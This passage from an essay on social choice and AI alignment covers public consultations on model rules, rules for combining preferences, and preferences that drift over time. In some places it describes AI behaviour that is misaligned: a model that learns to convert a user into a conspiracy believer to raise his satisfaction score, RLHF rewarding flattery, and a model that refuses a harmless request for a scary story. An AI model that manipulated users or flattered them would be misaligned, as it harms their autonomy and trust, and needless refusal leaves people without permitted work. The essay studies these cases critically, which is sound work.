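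Developers can limit this risk by recruiting annotators themselves, assigning comparisons at random and checking for groups whose labels are unusually similar. Checking for similar labels could also penalise people who sincerely agree. A strategyproof rule removes each person's reason to lie, but it doesn't stop a group from filling the panel with its own supporters, who can get what they want by answering honestly.

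## Whose preferences are collected and what public consultations found

Before a rule can combine preferences, somebody has to choose the participants, the questions and the options. Organised groups may try to fill a panel with their supporters, but the choice of participants affects the result even when nobody is trying to cheat.

Suppose a developer must decide whether a model should generally be cautious or frank. On medical questions, 70 percent of people prefer caution, but on political questions only 40 percent do. If a survey's questions are half medical and half political, caution wins by 55 percent to 45. If only a quarter are medical, frankness wins by 52.5 percent to 47.5, even though people's preferences are the same.

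The choice of whose preferences to collect also matters. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that language models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. The annotators and the training text are probably both causes.

### What a sample can establish

Because a developer cannot ask everyone about every issue, *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) examines what a developer can learn by asking some people about some issues. Each data point is a randomly chosen person's answer on a randomly chosen issue, and more important issues are more likely to be chosen. The developer then picks a policy, meaning an answer to every issue, from the policies the model can follow.

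For yes-or-no issues, Qiu scores a policy by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. With a large enough sample, every available policy's score in the sample is very likely to be within a small margin *ε* of its score in the whole population. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the number of answers required is proportional to

*d*/*ε*²

Here *d* measures the flexibility of the set of available policies, defined as the largest number of issues on which the set includes every possible combination of answers. A more flexible set needs more data because one of its policies may fit chance features of the sample instead of the population's views. Halving the margin takes about four times as many answers, regardless of the size of the population. If the developer picks the policy that agrees with the most answers in the sample, its score in the population will be within 2*ε*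 of the best available policy's score.

This is a good argument for consulting a modest number of people, provided the sample is random. People who sign up for paid surveys are not a random sample of the public, and collecting more answers from them doesn't correct for that. The theorem also assumes the importance of each issue is already known, although that importance determined the choice between caution and frankness. The score, like a vote, doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

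Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem for sample-based rules when each issue has three or more options. So although a bigger sample makes the estimates more accurate, someone still has to choose between voting rules.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, launched in 2016, was an online game about self-driving cars that could not avoid killing someone. Visitors saw two possible outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

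The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many would die, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers. Three clusters emerged:

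- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

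The clusters differed mainly in how strongly they held their preferences, so a single worldwide average would hide those differences but still match the direction of most countries' preferences. Dividing the 492,921 people who completed a survey about themselves by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

Visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, so pooling the answers would give one country over 4,000 times the influence of another. Awad and colleagues point out that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers, which is some evidence that the regional differences are real.

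The format of the questions is a more serious problem. Visitors had to pick who would die, so they could not say that a car should ignore people's ages or choose by lot. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Someone who agreed might have clicked at random, and the analysis would have treated them as having no preference about age.

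### A constitution from the public

Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles, called a "constitution", to guide comparisons. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried replacing the company's principles with the public's. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted careless answers.

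Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They ranked these by Polis's measure of agreement across opinion groups and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The participants formed two opinion groups. To qualify, a statement needed approval from about 85 percent of each group, or an equivalent combination of approval rates.

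The researchers merged similar statements to produce a constitution of 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

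| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and just barely. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was relatively large for disability.

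In opinion polls, the model trained on the public's principles matched the answers of every US political group less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted it to do so, since people can hold strong political views and still prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics.

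Other effects probably surprised the participants. One principle was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. People who voted for a less scary AI may have been thinking of threatening robots rather than ghost stories. They voted without seeing how the principle would change the model's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples in future.

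### Disagreement about actual answers

For a larger project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, some about their values or about topics that divide their communities. They received up to four responses from different models and rated each from "terrible" to "perfect".

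Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI system from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people agreed about them. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

Participants ranked the models differently depending on who they were and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2.

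Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that chose one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people rated lower on average. All-male panels tended to choose models that served everyone else less well. In the US data, panels of 100 white people seemed to produce higher average satisfaction across the whole population than representative panels of the same size, but non-white people were worse off.

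The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of receiving the highest rating against three randomly chosen rivals. The researchers conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The figure is weaker evidence of conflicting values than it seems, because four equally good models would each win 25 percent of the time, and a model can write a better answer to one prompt than to another. Length, formatting and refusals to answer also affected the ratings. But people still differed when they had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

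All the participants in PRISM were English-speaking online workers, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. PRISM also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so participants could not reward detail.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts for which the best answer was debatable, and explained their choices.

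OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The participants agreed with these rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure measures participants' agreement with one model's reading of the document, not with the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. It may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it could predict what people like. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another.

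A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company clarified that its models may write political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, another change that participants supported.

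There are good reasons not to follow the participants automatically. They ranked responses to individual prompts, and someone who sees a few persuasive messages can't easily judge what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. But the survey was only advisory, because the company decided for itself which disagreements to act on.

OpenAI acknowledges several limits of the survey. The sample was small, and every participant had to read English. The company chose the prompts and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants also didn't have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI adds that relying on so many automated steps may make the process less legitimate, because people find those steps harder to understand.

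### Who has the last word

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) attributes many changes to its rules to feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone at the company can propose a change. A group of staff from different departments approves the final version, and the public has no vote.

Anthropic has not based its current rules on a public vote. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents the constitution as the company's own vision for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. The full text, *Claude's Constitution*, is the "final authority" on that vision. It credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, but these were selected contributors rather than a sample of the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the company also asked 81,000 Claude users in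 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Such a survey can show the company what its users hope for without giving them any control over the rules.

OpenAI's earlier programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams across 12 countries to try out methods of public participation, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers both this programme and Collective Constitutional AI, concludes that efforts to make alignment more democratic do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted. This fairly describes who holds power, although OpenAI's revisions show that consultation can change the wording of a rule.

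*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with people's preferences from giving people collective control over it. Control depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. By this standard, the public has had very little control. In both companies' exercises, participants could influence the content of some rules, but the organisers chose the participants, set the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

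### Whether the consensus is real

Huang and colleagues argue that their results show broad agreement, possibly across partisan divisions, about how AI should behave. They scored each statement's divisiveness from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly. The median across all 275 statements, including the less popular ones, was 0.25, equivalent to a split of 87.5 percent to 12.5. OpenAI's participants lived in many more countries and judged specific responses, yet they mostly agreed with the company's principles on honesty and fairness. PRISM's participants also agreed that accuracy and helpfulness are important.

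The agreement is probably real, but much of it concerns principles that few people would oppose, such as that a chatbot shouldn't be dishonest or abusive. A constitution is most useful when good principles conflict, and the method Huang and colleagues used tends to remove those cases. One statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both opinion groups, so the public constitution gives no rule for choosing between them. The researchers had written both statements as examples to start the discussion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

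The small number of votes per statement makes it somewhat uncertain which statements belonged in the constitution. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, about 50 of them from the smaller opinion group. With 50 votes, an approval rate of 85 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance probably determined whether some borderline statements were included.

Agreement on principles may also be a poor predictor of what people will choose. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants said beforehand were important and their later reasons for choosing particular responses. They warn that features of the conversations or the study's design might explain the weak correlations. Still, the finding is consistent with OpenAI's survey, where disagreements appeared once people had to judge specific political or sexual content.

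Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, asks who counts as "the public" in such exercises. The term could mean AI users, study participants, poll respondents, or anyone who chooses to report a problem, and each group leaves somebody out. Records of real conversations show how people use a product, but not why they use it or what happens afterwards, and they contain nothing from people who avoid it. Researchers can ask more detailed questions in a paid study, but Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. It isn't clear how this affects who takes part.

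The choice of whom to ask can reverse the result. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that consulted only its users would therefore get a misleading picture of public opinion, however many of them it asked. The rules may still affect people who were not consulted, for example when an employer uses a model to screen their job applications.

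Dai still thinks polls can reveal the general mood, even if nobody should trust their exact percentages. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly describes polls as broad indicators that can't settle which regulations the public wants. Both views fit the evidence from these exercises, which is more useful for identifying widely shared concerns than for deciding where to draw a contested line.

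Other critics object to treating agreement as proof that a rule is right. *Position* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. It also argues that in practice a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows the preferences of whichever people the developer's annotation budget covered. Better sampling could reduce this second problem, but the first would remain even with a perfect sample. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for combining people's values, warns that the choice of participants, questions and voting rule can make an unrepresentative result look democratic.

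Supporters can also claim too much. In evaluating Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues tested the models' abilities, biases and political answers and had people rate their responses, but didn't ask whether the public considered the public's constitution or the developer's more legitimate. Yet *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* cites the work as showing that constitutions written by the public can match or exceed developers' own in legitimacy.

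A stronger test of consensus would use two random samples of everyone the rules affect, including people who don't use AI. The first sample would vote on principles and on specific conflicts between them. The second would judge the responses of a model trained on the result, without knowing which principles the first had chosen. If the second sample disliked those responses, the first sample would have agreed more on the wording of the principles than on how a model should behave.

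## Whether one function can follow differing beliefs and changing preferences

Even a consensus that passed such a test might not last. People may agree on a decision only because they expect different results from it, and their agreement can end when they see the results. Their preferences may also change, partly because of the AI systems they use.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem, the main argument for adding up utilities, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which people disagree. Two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85 percent sure that he will win. A duel is therefore worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each, so both prefer it to no duel.

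If the group averages the two men's utilities, it values either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. It then prefers no duel, whatever it believes about who would win, and so overrules the men's unanimous preference for one.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, proved that this conflict is general. When people differ in both beliefs and utilities, a group without a dictator generally cannot combine them into one set of beliefs and one utility function and still respect unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds a similar conflict among people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, even if they all hold the same range.

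The unanimity condition is the natural one to weaken. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a group need not follow a unanimous preference when its members hold it for conflicting reasons. For example, all the citizens of a state might want it to leave a union, some because they think independence will open the state to the world and others because they think independence will close it off.

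Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow a unanimous judgment only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's beliefs must then be a weighted average of its members' beliefs, and its utilities a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The two men in the duel disagree about who would win, so the group no longer has to follow their unanimous judgment.

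But people can agree on a probability because each is missing information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this "complementary ignorance". Suppose Ann has seen one coin land heads and Bob has seen another land heads. Each thinks there is an even chance that the coins match, so both would accept a deal that pays each person 3 if the coins differ and costs each person 1 if they match. The weakened condition makes the group accept too, although if Ann and Bob shared what they had seen, they would know they were going to lose.

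Averaged beliefs also respond badly to new evidence. A version of the duel from *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) has three possibilities.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's beliefs | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its average belief, the chance that the first man is stronger rises to 50/60, or 83 percent. If each man updates his own belief first, the two beliefs become 94 and 50 percent, which average 72 percent. With the utilities in this version, the group favours a duel when this chance is above 80 percent, so it favours one only if it averages before the news.

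Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid this only by taking a geometric average of beliefs while still adding up utilities. For two people with equal weight, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The answer is 80.5 percent in either order. The method also solves the problem with the coins, because Ann rules out tails for one coin and Bob rules it out for the other. However, anyone who is certain that something is impossible rules it out for the whole group, even if they are wrong.

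### Shifting weight to the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as two countries, that must agree on how a shared AI system will behave as it keeps making decisions for them. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. If their beliefs differ, a policy that gives each party's interests a fixed weight is usually not efficient.

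Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

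Critch proves that every efficient policy works in a similar way. After observing *o*, the machine must maximise

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *U*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *U*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights Alice and Bob agreed on, *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities they assigned in advance to what the machine has observed, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the utilities they now expect from its next action. The probabilities appear because an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the utilities the two parties expect at the start, and each party's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, using that party's own probabilities.

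If the weights start out equal and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

Small differences in accuracy add up to large differences in weight. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 60 percent every day and Bob puts it at 50 percent. If it rains on 120 of the next 200 days, her weight grows to 56 times his, and his preferences have little effect on what the machine does.

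The best defence of this arrangement is that both parties chose it, each expecting to gain, but the duellists also chose their duel. Splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, whereas the bet always produces 30 and leaves somebody with nothing. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) accepts trades based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but questions trades based on incompatible beliefs, because somebody must be mistaken. It proposes counting an exchange as an improvement only if some shared belief would make everyone want it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third.

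Predicting well is also a poor reason for someone's interests to count for more. A group could use the better forecaster's beliefs for everyone and keep the weights on people's interests fixed. Each party would expect to gain less at the start, but a bad forecaster would not lose all influence.

A machine that serves only Alice is also efficient, so Critch does not present efficiency as enough for a fair agreement. The theorem assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one party may have information that the other would pay for, and both may gain by misreporting their beliefs. The result therefore suits a contract between well-informed parties who can refuse to sign much better than it suits a public system, where the people who predict badly may be those with the least access to information.

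### Patient and impatient people

People who agree on all the facts can still differ in how patient they are. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value now of one unit of utility received a period later. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and the group averages their utilities.

| Value now of one unit of utility | Now | In one period | In two periods | In three periods |
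|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Group's discount factor for that period | – | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Ann and Bob each discount at a constant rate, but the group becomes more patient about periods further away, because Bob hardly cares about them and Ann's view dominates the average. This makes the group break its own plans. Suppose it can have 10 units after one period or 14 after two. It values these at 7 and 7.42, so it plans to wait for the 14. One period later, the choice is between 10 now and 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 for waiting, so it takes the 10. Neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind, since Ann always wanted to wait and Bob never did.

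Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this problem extends beyond averaging. If members have different discount factors, every way of combining their utilities that respects unanimity and has no dictator produces plans that are inconsistent over time. Voting doesn't help, because it produces cycles unless the available options are severely restricted. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose payments on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

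Millner and Heal point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group whose preferences depend on the date can still be consistent over time. It can keep to its plans by continuing to value everything from the day it made them. In the example, Ann's weight relative to Bob's would then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each period, reaching 357 to 1 after ten periods. The most patient member would come to control the group's choices, much as the best predictor does when those choices are efficient.

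Millner and Heal add that people's own choices cannot settle which property a group should have. An AI system serving such a group would face the same decision. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that the system could be consistent only if its rewards depended on the past as well as the present.

### Real change and noise

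Ann and Bob at least keep the same preferences throughout. Real people often answer the same question differently a few days later, and a system has to determine whether they have changed their minds.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and they changed it more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

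The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Constant random error would not cause such a decline, so some of the change was probably systematic, though not necessarily moral progress. Some participants considered fewer factors over time, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired of the survey. It is impossible to tell which from their choices alone, and two weeks is too short to observe the slower changes that matter most for a long-lived system.

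### Preferences that the system itself changes

AI systems can also change people's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Such influence can be beneficial. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

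Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a system can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, measured at each moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that satisfaction scores alone can't show whether a system respects people or shapes what they want.

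Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding which preferences a system should serve.

| Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Those the person starts with | They can lock the person into views they would otherwise outgrow |
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
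| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the next step only | Some influence works at once, and the system can't plan |
| An idealised or "correct" set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those the person might come to have | Often the only action that satisfies them all is to do nothing |

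An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit strengthens the objection to initial preferences. Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him into a life he comes to dislike, and then keep him there. Regular retraining might not correct the opposite mistake. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers collect his preferences, he may tell them each time that he wants to stay one.

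People often understand a choice better afterwards, which is a reason to evaluate a system by their later preferences. But this approach also gives the system the most freedom to manipulate those preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles this approach, because annotators judge a response after reading it, which can reward flattery or a false air of authority.

Idealised preferences, such as those in coherent extrapolated volition, would exclude views that result from manipulation, but somebody would have to decide which changes count as improvements. Bob's conversion could have exactly the same numbers as the case of a reluctant student who learns to love mathematics, so only a moral judgment can distinguish them.

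The last standard in the table requires unanimity among one person's possible selves. The system may influence the person only if every one of those selves prefers the result to having no system. Bob's two selves disagree, so the system must leave him alone. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would instead take a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. This lets the system act in more cases, but it treats one person as a group and so raises the question of how to set the weights.

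None of the eight standards works everywhere, although Carroll and colleagues note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. In practice, the choice of standard depends on the stakes. A music service can follow users' current tastes with little risk. A system that discusses politics or gives therapy needs limits on its influence even when users are satisfied, and its developers will have to defend those limits on moral grounds.

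### Surveys that keep up

The simplest way to track a public's changing values is to survey people repeatedly. Suppose a developer moves its estimate of those values a fraction *λ* of the way towards each new survey result. If the values drift by a steady amount *v* between surveys, the estimate ends up trailing them by *v*/*λ*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* derives this result for a personal assistant that learns its user's values.

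A higher *λ* reduces the delay but removes less noise. With *λ* at 0.1, the estimate trails by ten surveys' worth of drift but removes about 95 percent of the variance from independent random errors. With *λ* at 0.5, it trails by two surveys' worth but removes two thirds of the variance. Repeating some questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, would help a developer estimate the noise and choose between these settings.

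An outdated estimate can also slow people's adaptation to changing circumstances. In the simplest version of the assistant model, the assistant pulls people back towards its old estimate of them as they adapt. With the default settings, this doubles how far they lag behind their circumstances. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including the doubtful one that each environment has a best set of values, so it illustrates a risk but does not measure it.

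Surveys of users can't show whether the system caused a change in their views. Developers could estimate how those views would have developed without the system by comparing users with similar people who don't use it, or by giving some people access at random. The comparison becomes harder as more people use AI, because even non-users hear opinions from users.

### Votes that compensate past losers

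A group that makes many decisions can also keep its members' support by ensuring that nobody always loses. In perpetual voting, people approve the options they like in each round, and those who have lost before get more weight. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) studies several such rules. One, Perpetual PAV, gives each person a weight of 1/(1 + the number of past decisions they approved of).

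Suppose three people want A every week and two want B. Majority voting would choose A every time.

| Week | Total weight for A | Total weight for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | A, if ties go to A |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | B |

A wins three times and B twice, in proportion to their support. This is the reverse of the rule for an efficient machine, under which someone who loses a bet loses influence over later decisions.

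An organiser could exploit a weakness in Perpetual PAV. If the five people first make ten decisions that everyone approves of, their weights start at 1/11 instead of 1, so one more win changes them little. A then wins six times in a row before B wins once. The rule also sets no limit on how many times in a row people who won often in the past can lose.

A rule called Perpetual Reset prevents such streaks by adding 1 to a person's weight after each loss and returning it to 1 after a win. With five voters, nobody can lose more than seven times in a row. But in the example it would alternate between A and B, giving B more than its fair share. Lackner and Maly prove that rules based only on the number of wins, or only on the number of losses, can satisfy at most one of three conditions: limited losing streaks, proportional results, and no effect of unanimous decisions on other decisions. A more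 complicated rule, Perpetual Consensus, meets all three.

These rules treat every decision as equally important, so a group could compensate someone for losing a vote on privacy with a win on formatting. They also give people a reason to withhold approval from an option that will win anyway, since withholding it keeps their weight high. The rules also need people to keep voting. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates for absent voters, which would bring back the problem of whether a delegate's views are really its user's.

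### A constitution revised in rounds

Some rules have to stay in force between votes. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a written constitution for a national AI model, with Denmark as their example, that citizens and developers would revise in rounds. Citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a joint committee decides on them. Each provision has one of three labels:

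- Settled: discussion has produced a text without serious objection.
- Contested: informed people still disagree, so the constitution records a main version and one or more minority versions.
- Underdetermined: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because laws differ between countries.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, comes from an identifiable part of the public, and concerns values rather than facts. The committee regularly reviews contested provisions and can make a minority version the main one. For a contested provision, a model might present several views, follow the main version by default, or refer the question to a person.

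Each provision must also come with its justification, which would help expose cases like the duel, where people support the same text because they expect opposite results. Recording minority versions would also show whether the same group kept losing.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. They counted the process as robust if at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95 percent of runs. It met this standard when up to 55 percent of citizens were malicious and proposed harmful provisions, and when up to 80 percent were malicious and flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement.

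Most of this robustness comes from assuming that developers hold half the committee's seats and are all honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious and mixed both tactics, the typical share of harmless provisions was 58 percent if developers held half the seats, and zero if they held a quarter or none. Giving developers three quarters of the seats raised the share to 100 percent, but would leave the public with little power. Even without malicious citizens, the committee could not keep up with its workload. It finished with a backlog of 465 items and adopted only 77 percent of the harmless proposals.

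The simulation tests security more than the ability to follow a changing public. When the program creates a provision, it fixes whether the provision is harmful and whether people really disagree about it. Nobody's values change during the 100 rounds, and a fifth of newly settled provisions become permanent. A trial with real participants would have to run long enough for some of them to change their minds, and then check whether the text and the behaviour of a model trained on it had changed too.
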